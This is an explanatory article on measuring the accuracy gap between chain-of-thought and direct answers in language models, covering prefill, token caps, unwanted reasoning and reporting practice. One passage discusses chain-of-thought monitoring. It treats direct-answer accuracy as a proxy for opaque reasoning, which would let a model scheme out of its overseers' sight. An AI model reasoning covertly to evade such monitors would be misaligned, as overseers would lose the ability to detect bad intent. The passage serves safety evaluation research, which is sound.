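# Measuring the accuracy gap between chain-of-thought and direct answering

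## The two ways of answering and why they are compared

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a question, it can write out its working before stating a result, or it can state the result straight away. The written working is called chain of thought (CoT), and an answer given without it is called a direct answer. On many questions, especially in mathematics and symbol manipulation, the same model answers more accurately when it writes out its working first. Researchers measure the difference by asking the model the same questions both ways and subtracting its direct-answer accuracy from its chain-of-thought accuracy.

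Measuring two accuracies that can be fairly compared is harder than subtracting one from the other, and understanding why requires some knowledge of how a model produces text.

### Tokens, layers and forward passes

Models work on tokens, pieces of text that are typically a short word or a fragment of a longer one. Numbers are also split, as in an example from *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024), where 1854 consists of two tokens, "185" and "4".

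A model produces one token at a time. In each run through the network, called a forward pass, it processes all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A simple rule then picks one token, often the most probable. The model repeats this with the chosen token added to the end of the text, so a reply of 200 tokens takes 200 forward passes.

Nearly all leading models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers in each forward pass. Large models have from a few dozen to more than a hundred layers. For each token, the network holds a long list of numbers called the hidden state. Each layer computes a token's new hidden state from the previous layer's hidden states for that token and the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model uses the hidden state at the final position to compute the probabilities for the next token.

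Sprague and colleagues use tokens to define the two ways of answering more strictly. A direct answer contains only the answer's tokens, here "185" and "4". A chain of thought is a longer sequence that includes other tokens, such as the seven that spell "1856 minus 2 equals 1854".

### One word problem, two replies

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows two replies to a question about how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The direct reply is wrong and reads, in full, "The answer is 27."

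The other reply first restates the facts: "The cafeteria had 23 apples originally. They used 20 to make lunch." It then subtracts, "So they had 23 - 20 = 3," and adds the new apples to that 3: "They bought 6 more apples, so they have 3 + 6 = 9." It ends with the correct answer, "The answer is 9."

Almost any current model would get this problem right both ways, so the example is dated. It still shows that the comparison keeps the network and the question fixed and changes only the text between the question and the answer.

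One problem proves little, so evaluators run hundreds or thousands. Let C be the percentage of questions a model gets right with chain of thought, and D the percentage it gets right with direct answers to the same questions. Then

gap = C − D,

in percentage points. Wei and colleagues tested PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems. It solved 18% directly and 57% with chain of thought, so the gap was 57 − 18 = 39 points. Other names for the same quantity are in circulation: Sprague and colleagues write of a CoT "delta", while Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, speak of a "gain". It can also be negative, when a model talks itself out of answers it would otherwise have got right.

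### Why writing the steps down can help

Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for the company's Claude models, illustrates written reasoning by finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. Euclid's method divides the larger number by the smaller and keeps the remainder. Here, 462 goes into 1071 twice and leaves 147. Then 147 goes into 462 three times and leaves 21. Since 21 goes into 147 exactly, the answer is 21. The second division can't start until the first has produced the 147. A step that depends on an earlier result in this way is called a serial step.

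Within a forward pass, results move only from earlier layers to later ones. In a hypothetical 40-layer network where each division takes 12 layers, the first remainder is ready at layer 12, the second at layer 24 and the third at layer 36. The four remaining layers are too few for another division, so a pair of numbers that needs five divisions will not fit in one pass. In general, if a network has L layers and each serial step uses s of them, one pass has room for at most L/s steps, rounded down.

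Once the model writes "147" as a token, the next forward pass takes it in at the first layer, just as it takes in the question, so the second division can use all 40 layers. The model can repeat this for as many divisions as the problem needs. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe the written text as a form of working memory and point out that it is the only way information in a transformer can get from a later layer back to an earlier one.

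The restriction is on depth, the number of steps that must be done in sequence. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) stress in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that a transformer does an enormous amount of work in parallel and that only its capacity for sequential work is small. For example, checking whether any of a hundred numbers is negative takes a hundred comparisons, which can all be done at once. Euclid's method on two numbers may take only a handful of divisions, but each one after the first needs the result of the one before.

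A direct answer usually takes several tokens, and so several forward passes, too, but the argument still holds. The words "The answer is" are the same whether 9 or 27 comes next, so they carry no intermediate result back to the first layer.

*Hopping Too Late* (2024) shows the bottleneck in real networks, using questions that require two facts in order, with the second lookup depending on the first. The experimenters recorded the hidden state at a later layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the recorded state at an earlier layer in the same position. This corrected about 32% to 66% of the answers a model had originally got wrong, depending on the model and the token position. In those cases, the model had evidently computed the information it needed, but too late for the remaining layers to produce the answer. The rates are somewhat inflated because the experimenters tried many combinations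 of layers. The intervention works roughly as a written token does in ordinary use, by making a later layer's result available to earlier layers.

The argument implies that a chain of steps must go through the text once it is long enough, but it does not establish how long that is for a given model. Real networks do not use a fixed number of layers for each step, and they may recall an answer outright or find a route with fewer sequential steps. The argument also does not guarantee that a human reader will understand what the model writes. Korbak and colleagues think readers generally can, because models learn to write from human text, but that is an observation about how models have turned out so far.

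### From worked examples to reasoning by default

The modern comparison dates from 2022, when Wei and colleagues used few-shot prompting, which places a few solved examples before the real question so that the model imitates their form. The examples for direct answering gave each question with only its answer, while the eight they wrote for chain-of-thought also showed the working. They used the same model for both, without retraining it.

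The benefit appeared only once models reached around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and were less accurate than when they answered directly. The benefit also grew with the difficulty of the problem. For the largest models, accuracy more than doubled on GSM8K, but on single-step problems it barely changed or fell. One would expect this pattern if writing out the steps gave models serial computation they otherwise lacked, but harder problems also differ from easy ones in other ways.

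Later that year, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) found in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that the solved examples were unnecessary. They started the answer with "Let's think step by step", let the model continue, and then appended a second phrase, such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", to get the final answer. Their main model was OpenAI's text-davinci-002.

| Task | Direct (D) | Chain of thought (C) | Gap |
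|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (word problems with several steps) | 17.7% | 78.7% | +61.0 |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 0.2% | 57.6% | +57.4 |
| GSM8K | 10.4% | 40.7% | +30.3 |
| SingleEq (easier word problems) | 74.6% | 78.0% | +3.4 |
| AddSub (easier word problems) | 72.2% | 69.6% | −2.6 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 68.8% | 64.6% | −4.2 |

These results made the prompt famous, but the same experiments also show that the measured gap can depend heavily on how the prompt ends. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, direct accuracy was 12.7% when the prompt ended with a phrase tailored to the answer format and 54.3% when it ended with a plain "The answer is". Chain-of-thought accuracy barely changed, at 54.8% and 52.3% respectively, so the gap was 42.1 points with the first ending and −2.0 with the second. Random guessing would get about half of these questions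 right, so the 12.7% score is unlikely to reflect reasoning ability. Many replies probably lacked a yes or no that the scoring could pick out.

Developers have since built chain-of-thought reasoning into the models. According to Korbak and colleagues, they train reasoning models to reason at length before acting or answering, and the training rewards the final result without directly supervising the text that leads to it. Many of these models have a built-in reasoning mode, in which the model produces a chain of thought before its visible reply. The user may see only a summary of that text, or none of it.

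Several of the newest models no longer allow reasoning to be turned off. Anthropic lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 among the models that reject a request to disable thinking, and OpenAI says in its documentation that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol do not accept a reasoning effort of "none". Getting a direct answer from these models therefore takes extra effort, whereas in 2022 evaluators had to prompt a model to get it to reason.

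### What the gap is for

The most practical use of the comparison is deciding when reasoning is worth the extra computing time. Every token takes time to compute, and the two ways of answering differ greatly in length. On one question about dividing by a fraction, a model that Ariel and colleagues tested used 12 tokens to give a wrong direct answer and 218 to reach the correct answer through a chain of thought. Reasoning models can use many more. OpenAI says they use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens for reasoning, and it bills for all of them.

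Whether reasoning is worth the extra money depends on the task. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares free reasoning with immediate answers on questions about future events, using a model specialized in forecasting. Reasoning scored only 1.9 points higher, and immediate answers were 50 to 70 times cheaper. The two methods gave the same answer on 67% of the test questions. If a direct answer costs 1 unit, reasoning on 100 questions costs an additional 4,900 to 6,900 units and yields 1.9 more correct answers, or roughly 2,600 to 3,600 units per additional correct answer. With a gap of 39 points, like PaLM's on GSM8K, the same price ratio would give about 126 to 177 units.

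Other researchers care less about the price of the reasoning than about what it contributes. They can change one part of the reasoning at a time and measure how much of the accuracy gap remains. In an early test, Wei and colleagues prompted models to replace the reasoning with a row of dots as long as the equation needed to solve the problem. Accuracy stayed at about the level of direct answering, so extra tokens alone did not account for the gain in those models.

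Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, tried to close the gap without the long reasoning. Across 25 tasks, LLaMA 3.1 8B averaged 46% with direct answers and 69% with chain of thought, and Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 52% and 77%. They then adjusted the hidden state at the end of the direct prompt once, before the model wrote anything. Direct accuracy rose to 85% and 86%, above chain of thought in both models, with about a tenth of the tokens. This doesn't prove that the reasoning was superfluous, because to build the adjustment for a question, they had to sort hidden states from that question's own chain of thought by whether they led to the correct answer. The experiment shows that a short route to the answer exists inside these networks, but it doesn't give a model a way to find that route on a new question.

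The remaining use is in AI safety, where the concern is opaque reasoning, which happens inside the network and does not appear in the model's written text. People who oversee AI systems can read a chain of thought and look for signs of bad intent. This check is most useful on tasks the model cannot do without writing, and has little value if the model can plan silently. Ryan Greenblatt, in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (2025), calls opaque reasoning ability a key risk factor for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own. He uses accuracy on mathematics problems that the model must answer at once as a proxy for that ability. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a companion measure that is calculated from a network's design and grows roughly with its number of layers. They recommend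 using it alongside tests of what models can do without chain of thought, since it measures how much silent reasoning a design allows but not how well a model uses that capacity.

For this purpose D matters more than the gap. Suppose one model has D at 20% and C at 60%, and its successor has D at 50% and C at 90%. The gap is 40 points for both, but the successor solves two and a half times as many problems without writing any reasoning that an overseer could read. If a model includes a few lines of working in a supposedly direct answer, D wrongly counts that written reasoning as reasoning done without writing.

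## Obtaining a direct answer that contains no reasoning

Models often write out their working even when an evaluator tells them not to. When Ariel and colleagues asked the model the fraction question described above and told it to give only the final answer, without any working, it wrote 84 tokens, starting with the rule that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal. An evaluator who counts that reply as a direct answer is comparing two responses that both contain written reasoning.

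How the evaluator obtained the direct answer matters. A requested direct answer is whatever the model writes when asked for the answer alone. For a forced direct answer, the evaluator writes the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cuts the reply off a few tokens later. Most published gaps were measured using requested answers. Only four of the 20 comparisons that Ariel and colleagues reviewed constrained the direct answer.

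### Why a request often fails

Many models have a reasoning mode that can be switched off, but this only removes the separate block of reasoning. The model can still reason in its ordinary reply. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in six models, with reasoning switched off in five and at its lowest setting in the sixth. A language model judged whether the text around each answer contained at least one step of inference, such as a calculation or the elimination of an option. Its judgments matched those of five human annotators 98.8% of the time on average. The table gives the share of replies that contained such a step.

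| Type of question | Reasoning mode off, no further instruction | Also told to answer "directly without any reasoning" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.15% | 0.12% |
| Multiple choice | 45.57% | 5.39% |
| Open-ended mathematics | 99.69% | 62.00% |

The instruction to answer without reasoning nearly works for yes-or-no questions but mostly fails for open-ended mathematics, where the accuracy gap tends to be largest. It also lowered accuracy on the open-ended problems by about 15 points, which is consistent with some replies losing useful reasoning.

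Part of the difference comes from the form of the answer rather than the subject. Lei and colleagues took multiple-choice questions with numeric answers and rewrote them as open-ended questions and as questions asking whether a proposed answer was correct. They gave all three versions to Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode off. The model wrote out some inference in 87% of replies to the multiple-choice version, 90% of replies to the open-ended version, and 37% of replies to the version with a proposed answer.

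Models also tend to reason on the questions they would be most likely to get wrong if they answered directly. Ariel and colleagues rated each question's difficulty by how often other models got it wrong when forced to answer directly. On both of their mathematics benchmarks, the odds that a model would answer at length rose by about 11% for every 10 points of difficulty.

### Ways to keep reasoning out

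The simplest measure is a firmer instruction. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), Greenblatt tells the model to answer immediately in a fixed format and adds "No explanation, no words, no reasoning, just the number." Such wording helps only partly. Ariel and colleagues found that practically every reply on GSM8K ran past 16 tokens when the prompt gave no instruction about working, and a third still did when it forbade working "under any circumstances".

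Examples are often more effective than instructions at eliciting a direct answer. Greenblatt puts ten solved problems before the real one, each formatted as an earlier exchange in which the model replied with a bare answer. The model then tends to continue the pattern. In experiments by Ariel and colleagues, five examples with bare answers cut the share of long replies on GSM8K from 43.7% to 4.0%. However, examples also teach the model the expected format, which can raise its score independently of any reasoning.

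Prefill goes further by fixing how the reply begins. A chat model receives the conversation as one text, with markers showing where each turn begins. Normally that text ends where the model's turn starts. With prefill, the evaluator adds the first few words of that turn, and the model continues as if it had written them. Greenblatt prefills "Answer:" for Anthropic's models. Ariel and colleagues prefill `\boxed{`, a typesetting command that models commonly use to box a final answer, so that the next token should already belong to the answer.

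Not every provider allows prefill. For models without it, Greenblatt puts "Answer:" at the end of the user's message, which is less effective because the model can still begin its reply with any text. With open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, an evaluator can also prefill a short, made-up reasoning block that is already closed. The model then skips its usual reasoning block, but it can still write out reasoning in the reply that follows.

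Models can still reason when the start of the answer is prefilled. Lei and colleagues began replies with "The answer is" and an open box, then let the models continue. Some models wrote their working inside the box, while others closed it and then explained the answer or replaced it with a different one.

A token cap prevents most of this. Ariel and colleagues stop the reply after 16 new tokens, which is enough for the longest answer on their mathematics benchmarks. They allow 64 for HotpotQA, where some answers are long names. The cap works properly only with the prefill. If the model were only asked for a direct answer and began reasoning instead, the cap would cut it off, and the scorer would mark the reply wrong even if the model could have answered directly.

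Finally, an evaluator can reject replies that contain reasoning. D then depends on whether the evaluator counts the rejected replies as wrong or drops those questions. Suppose a model writes reasoning on 30 of 100 questions and gets 42 of the other 70 right. If the rejected replies count as wrong, D is 42%. If the evaluator drops those questions, D is 42/70, or 60%, but the remaining 70 are probably easier than average. If the model had answered all 100 directly, it could have scored anywhere from 42% to 72%, so readers need the rejection rate to interpret D.

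### How much the choice changes the result

Ariel and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether the difference between requested and forced answers matters. Their main panel had 29 open-weight models of up to 35 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families. Each model answered the same questions with chain of thought, with a requested direct answer and with a forced direct answer. The questions came from GSM8K, the MATH-500 competition problems that have numeric answers, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of logic and language tasks. They held back a fourth benchmark, HotpotQA, until they had finished analysing the others. Its questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages.

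Small changes to a prompt can shift accuracy, so they ran every condition under 24 randomly drawn prompt templates and averaged the results. They then repeated the experiment on a second group of six mostly larger models, with up to 675 billion parameters. They also repeated it on Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model, with its reasoning mode switched off.

Their main measure of unwanted reasoning is w, the share of a model's answers that run past 16 tokens when it is asked to answer directly. Across the panel, w averaged 43% on both GSM8K and MATH-500 and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, individual models ranged from 0% to 100%.

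Length is an imperfect sign of reasoning, since a long reply may only restate the question. The experimenters therefore had Claude Opus 5 label whether 2,525 requested answers contained reasoning, without seeing which model wrote them or what the correct answer was. It found a step of reasoning in 63% of long answers on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard, but in no more than 1% of short answers. It agreed with two human raters about as often as they agreed with each other. Multiplying the long-answer shares by w suggests that about 27%, 29% and 14% of all requested answers on the three benchmarks contained written reasoning. So w overstates how often requested answers contain reasoning, although even the lower figures are large.

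To see the effect on the gap, let R be a model's accuracy with requested answers and F its accuracy with forced ones. The requested gap is C − R and the forced gap is C − F. Two of the larger models show how far these can diverge on GSM8K, under lenient scoring that accepts correct answers in the wrong format:

| Model | w | Requested gap | Forced gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.4% | 38.8 | 60.6 |
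| Mistral Large 3 | 0.3% | 40.4 | 40.6 |

Mistral benefits slightly more from chain of thought than Llama when measured by the requested gap, but Llama benefits 20 points more when measured by the forced gap. Mistral hardly ever answered at length when asked for a direct answer, so its two gaps are almost identical. Llama did so on about 40% of questions, so its requested gap leaves out much of its benefit from reasoning.

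The 29 models form 406 pairs. Switching from requested to forced answers reversed which model in a pair gained more in 20% of pairs on GSM8K and 21% on MATH-500. On BIG-Bench Hard, where one model dropped out, the switch reversed 18% of 378 pairs. Some of these pairs were nearly tied, but on MATH-500, 50 of the 314 pairs that differed by more than 5 points under both methods also reversed. Changing only the prompt template reversed 4% to 8% of pairs. Among the six additional models, switching from requested to forced answers reversed 9 of 45 pairs across the three main benchmarks.

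The accuracy of requested answers also depended on how the request was worded. Ariel and colleagues wrote four versions of the sentence requesting a final answer and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. On GSM8K, average requested accuracy exceeded forced accuracy by 6.8 to 17.8 points, depending on the version. Changing the sentence reversed the ranking of 13% of model pairs when they were compared on requested answers, and 1% when they were compared on forced ones. In every model whose w changed substantially between versions, requested accuracy rose with w while forced accuracy stayed flat. Because this pattern holds within each model, it is good evidence that the extra reasoning caused the higher scores.

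The same problem can change the apparent effect of other prompting methods. On GSM8K, showing the models five examples with bare answers lowered accuracy by 5.67 points on average when direct answers were requested, but raised it by 2.87 points when they were forced. The examples probably helped the models answer directly but also stopped most of their spontaneous reasoning. With requested answers, the loss of that reasoning outweighed the help.

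The choice of method also affects claims about model size. On MATH-500, the forced gap rose with size in four of eight model series, while the requested gap rose in seven. On BIG-Bench Hard, the forced gap rose with size in all eight series and the requested gap in six. An older finding that larger models gain more from chain of thought may therefore depend partly on the method used to obtain the direct answers.

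### Estimating the effect of unwanted reasoning

If w is known, simple arithmetic gives an estimate of how much the requested gap has shrunk. Assume that short requested answers are as accurate as forced answers and that long ones are as accurate as chain of thought. Requested accuracy is then a weighted average:

R = (1 − w)F + wC.

Subtracting both sides from C gives

C − R = (1 − w)(C − F).

The requested gap should equal the forced gap multiplied by the share of short answers. For example, if a model reasons at length on half the questions, its requested gap should be about half its forced gap.

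Qwen4-Max was the most accurate of the 36 models on both mathematics benchmarks, but it seldom answered directly when asked to. On the 398 numeric questions from MATH-500, 79% of its requested answers were long. Its forced gap was 16.0 points, so the formula predicts a requested gap of 0.21 × 16.0 = 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. The forced gap is about six times the measured requested gap, so a reader who saw only the latter would wrongly conclude that the model barely needs written reasoning for competition mathematics.

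Ariel and colleagues also ran Qwen4-Max on 100 questions from each benchmark. Accuracies and w are in percent and gaps in points.

| Benchmark | R | F | C | w | Requested gap | Forced gap | Predicted requested gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.9 | 90.2 | 96.3 | 76 | 1.4 | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| MATH-500 | 95.5 | 83.9 | 98.9 | 76 | 3.3 | 15.0 | 3.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 84.0 | 75.9 | 92.0 | 39 | 8.0 | 16.2 | 9.9 |
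| HotpotQA | 63.5 | 63.9 | 66.0 | 1 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

For HotpotQA, w here counts answers longer than 64 tokens.

Across the main panel, the correction was useful but less exact. On MATH-500, ranking models by the forced gap ordered 84 of the 406 pairs differently than ranking them by the requested gap. Multiplying each forced gap by 1 − w reduced the number of differently ordered pairs to 24. On GSM8K, the number fell only from 83 to 48. On BIG-Bench Hard, the correction helped only with lenient scoring.

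The formula's assumptions explain some of the remaining error. On MATH-500 questions that drew long requested answers, those answers were correct 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers and 46.9% for chain of thought. The long answers recovered about 70% of the difference between forced answers and chain of thought, while the formula assumes they recover all of it. Many of the long answers contained no reasoning, and the reasoning in the rest may have been briefer or less careful than a prompted chain of thought.

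The correction did not help on HotpotQA. Many answers are long names, so a reply can exceed 16 tokens without containing any reasoning, and only 20% of the replies that did so contained any. Raising the threshold to 64 tokens caught only 13% of the replies with reasoning. Chain of thought also added little accuracy, with a median forced gap of 0.7 points, so small differences between requested and forced answers reordered the models.

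When prefill is unavailable, inverting the formula by dividing the requested gap by 1 − w gives only a rough estimate of the forced gap. For Qwen4-Max on the 398 questions, the estimate is 2.7/0.21, or about 13 points, which is 3 points too low. The estimate becomes less reliable as w rises, because the divisor approaches zero and magnifies any error in the requested gap. At w = 1 there are no short answers, so the formula gives no estimate.

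The right gap to measure depends on the purpose. A company that will ask its deployed model for short answers should measure the requested gap, since any spontaneous reasoning will also occur in use. Ariel and colleagues simulated a team that could use chain of thought for only a third of its models and requested direct answers from the rest. On MATH-500, choosing that third by forced gaps instead of requested gaps reduced the gain by 13.08 points per chosen model. Someone studying how much a model can work out without writing out its reasoning needs the forced gap.

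### Models whose reasoning cannot be switched off

A prefill and a token cap are harder to trust when the model always reasons before its visible reply, because a one-word reply can follow thousands of hidden reasoning tokens.

Greenblatt faced this problem with Google's Gemini 3 Pro while testing questions that need several facts looked up in order. He accessed the model through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models. He prefilled the answer, limited the output to 20 tokens and placed 20 examples with bare answers before each question, which greatly reduced how often the model reasoned. He counted any reply that still contained reasoning as wrong.

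Greenblatt had two doubts about the results. The model may score below its real ability because the set-up is unlike anything it would normally encounter. It may also have sometimes reasoned without OpenRouter returning the reasoning text, which would make its score too high. He put the chance that this had significantly inflated the results at a bit less than 10%.

Two checks support that judgment. Gemini 3 Pro scored at or near chance on questions with four lookups, which are very hard to answer without writing anything down, so hidden reasoning should have raised its score. Greenblatt also raised the token limit well above 20 and found little change in accuracy, whereas hidden reasoning should have benefited from the extra tokens. Neither check is conclusive, since both rely on the provider's interface treating the limit as described. Another tester allowed Gemini 3 Pro a single token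 of output and still could not rule out that the interface was ignoring the limit and letting the model reason.

Rejecting replies that contain reasoning makes accuracy harder to compare across prompts when the rejection rate varies. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 53.2% on generated arithmetic problems when answering directly. Repeating the problem ten times in the prompt raised this to 68.3%, but adding a count from 1 to 100 after the problem lowered it to 31.8%. Greenblatt found elsewhere that changes like these could make Gemini return reasoning much more often. Some of the drop may therefore come from rejected replies rather than worse arithmetic, and accuracy alone is not enough to separate the two.

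Whether the method works can also depend on the prompt and the randomness of the output. On one question, Gemini 3 Pro consistently reasoned when Greenblatt made it choose the most probable token each time. With a little randomness, he could resample until a reply contained no reasoning, and the model then got the question right in all eight attempts. Resampling keeps the question in the test, but the accepted replies are still selected for containing no reasoning.

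### When forcing changes the answer

Writing the start of the model's reply for it can affect accuracy even when there was no reasoning to remove. Lei and colleagues tested three Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, comparing ordinary replies, with the reasoning mode off, to replies they had started with an open answer box.

| Type of question | Accuracy, reasoning mode off | Accuracy with prefill | Loss |
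|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 83.85% | 74.66% | 9.19 |
| Multiple choice | 77.68% | 59.93% | 17.75 |
| Open-ended mathematics | 83.78% | 32.76% | 51.01 |

Most of the loss on open-ended mathematics probably comes from removing written reasoning, which nearly every ordinary reply contained. This can't explain the yes-or-no result, because the models already wrote almost no reasoning there when given a strict instruction and no prefill. Adding the prefill still lowered accuracy by 9.27 points, so some of this loss must come from the prefill or the scoring. Lei and colleagues scored only the first box, even if the model corrected itself afterwards, and in some replies that box was empty or never closed.

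Forcing a direct answer can also raise the score. Ariel and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 36.2% on MATH-500 when they requested an answer and 50.7% when they began the answer for it, although only 4% of its requested answers were long. Since the model was hardly reasoning in either condition, the 14.5-point difference is little evidence of the value of written reasoning. For a model like this, comparing chain-of-thought with either direct condition does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

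Formatting alone can lower a direct-answer score. When asked for direct answers on GSM8K, the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B usually wrote a bare number without the box that the prompt required. The strict scorer could not parse 81% of its replies, and its accuracy was 11.4% under strict scoring. Accuracy rose to 40.2% with lenient scoring and to 51.2% with forced answers, which begin inside the box. The gap between chain-of-thought and requested direct answers is therefore 85.4 points with strict scoring and 56.8 with lenient scoring, while the gap with forced answers is about 46.

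### Telling a format failure from inability

A direct score near zero may mean that the model cannot do the task without reasoning, or that the evaluator failed to get a usable answer from it. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) favour the first explanation for Kimi-K2.5 and MiniMax-M2.5. They asked both models for direct answers to 100 questions per task. Kimi-K2.5 scored 3% on classifying film reviews as positive or negative and 2% on GSM8K, compared with 79% and 96% with chain of thought.

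To rule out a format problem, Basu and Chakraborty tried three versions of the direct prompt, including one with a system message that required exactly one word. Kimi scored 0% on both tasks, and MiniMax scored 0% to 1% on the film reviews. The researchers conclude that the models cannot produce correct answers without reasoning through the steps.

The film reviews are strong evidence against this conclusion. Guessing would have scored about 50%, as it would on the yes-or-no questions where Kojima and colleagues recorded 12.7%. The chance of guessing 3 or fewer out of 100 correctly is less than one in a trillion trillion. A model that reliably picked the wrong label would have to recognise the sentiment to do so. It is much more likely that most replies contained no answer the scorer could read.

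Blank replies are one possible cause. If a model puts its reasoning in a separate field and has a small token limit, it can reach the limit before it writes any visible answer. Basu and Chakraborty report no token limit, reasoning-mode setting or count of blank replies for these runs, so their results don't show whether this happened. Stricter formats would not have prevented blank replies, because all three prompts leave the model free to reason first.

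GSM8K allows no such simple test, since a random guess at an open-ended number is nearly always wrong. Kimi's 2% is still suspicious, because the model has about a trillion parameters, and the median model in Ariel and colleagues' panel, with no more than 35 billion, scored 25.9% on forced answers to the same benchmark. The 94-point gap that Basu and Chakraborty calculate for Kimi should not count as a measure of what reasoning contributes until someone has checked the direct replies.

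To identify the problem, the evaluator can compare the score with the guessing rate, then sort the replies into correct, wrong, unreadable, cut off and blank. Inability is a reasonable explanation if most failures are wrong answers in the right format, but not if most are blank or unreadable. The evaluator can also ask very easy questions in the same format, because if a model fails to give the sum of 2 and 2, the set-up is at fault. Where the possible answers are known in advance, the evaluator can restrict the model's output to them, so every reply is readable. Ariel and colleagues did this on BIG-Bench Hard, and switching from requested answers to restricted ones still reversed the order of 21% of model pairs. Unreadable restricted answers therefore did not cause these reversals.

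### What to report about the direct condition

Ariel and colleagues recommend that every report of a gap state how the evaluator obtained the direct answers and give w for each model. Counting w requires no answer key, and on mathematics 50 questions were enough to estimate it closely. The other problems described here call for a few more details:

- the exact request, the number of examples and whether they showed bare answers;
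- the reasoning-mode setting, and whether the provider returns all reasoning, a summary or nothing;
- the prefilled text and the token cap, if any;
- the number of replies rejected for containing reasoning, and whether they counted as wrong, were dropped or were sampled again;
- the share of blank, cut-off and unreadable replies, alongside the accuracy expected from guessing.

For Qwen4-Max on the 100 questions from MATH-500, a short entry could read: "Reasoning mode was off. Requested accuracy was 95.5%, with 76% of replies over 16 tokens. Forced accuracy was 83.9%, with the opening of the answer box prefilled and a cap of 16 tokens. Chain-of-thought accuracy was 98.9%."

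## Setting up the reasoning condition and computing the gap

The chain-of-thought score, C, depends on how the evaluator gets the model to reason, how much text the model may write, and how the scorer finds the answer in that text. Any of these choices can change the gap severalfold, even when the questions and direct answers stay the same.

### Choosing a form of reasoning

An evaluator can set up the reasoning condition by adding an instruction such as "Let's think step by step", showing the model worked examples, or turning on its built-in reasoning mode. Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Capable yet Parsimonious*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that still lets users turn the reasoning mode off. On the 33 problems from the February 2026 HMMT, a mathematics competition for high-school students, it scored 39.4% with the mode off. Asking it to work through each problem step by step,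 with the mode still off, raised this to 60.6%, a gap of 21.2 points.

They also used a set of 80 problems, the same 33 plus 47 harder ones, and tested the reasoning mode on it as well.

| Condition | Accuracy | Gap over "off" |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mode off | 25.0% | – |
| Off, with a step-by-step instruction | 36.3% | 11.3 |
| Reasoning mode at low effort | 78.8% | 53.8 |
| Reasoning mode at medium effort | 92.5% | 67.5 |
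| Reasoning mode at high effort | 97.5% | 72.5 |

Written reasoning seems to help this model a little when it comes from the step-by-step instruction, but it seems to account for most of what the model can do when the reasoning mode is set to high effort. Luo and colleagues observed that the replies to the instruction were mostly well-organised solutions, unlike the looser working of a typical chain of thought. The 25.0% score with the mode off is not a true direct-answer score, because those replies averaged 442 tokens, far more than a final answer needs. Even the largest of these gaps may therefore be too small.

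Reasoning modes also differ between providers. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares five leading models at each provider's lightest reasoning setting, and the number of reasoning tokens varied widely between models. Gemini 3 Flash had no true "off" setting, so the experiment compared minimal with low reasoning for that model. Two gaps labelled "reasoning on minus reasoning off" may therefore reflect quite different amounts of reasoning, so a report should give the setting and the average number of reasoning tokens.

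Telling a model to think step by step has much less effect if the model already reasons. *Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick et al., 2025) found that the instruction brought reasoning models only marginal gains while taking 20% to 80% more time. Such a test measures the value of the instruction, not of reasoning, because the model reasons in both conditions.

Worked examples matter less for newer models. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared them with a plain instruction to reason, mostly on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. On GSM8K, the examples appeared to help mainly because they taught the models to finish in a form the scoring script could read. The standard script took the last number in each reply as the answer and misread many answers that the models had put in a box. After Cheng and colleagues corrected the script, the plain instruction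 did as well or better in most cases, though some older or weaker models, such as LLaMA 2 7B, still benefited from the examples.

If the evaluator does use examples, both conditions need the same number of them, or the gap will include their other effects.

### Setting the token limit

An output limit that is more than enough for a direct answer can cut off a chain of thought before it reaches a result. In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions with its reasoning mode on and off, under the same limit.

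| Token limit | Mode off | Mode on | Gap | Replies finished with mode on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 87.5% | 18.0% | −69.5 | 1.4% |
| 512 | 93.1% | 56.9% | −36.2 | 37.4% |

The two settings reached the same accuracy only at a limit of 2,048 tokens. Replies with the mode off averaged about 150 tokens, enough to include written reasoning, so the experiment actually compares short reasoning with long reasoning.

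The negative gaps come from unfinished replies. If a share f of replies finish, then
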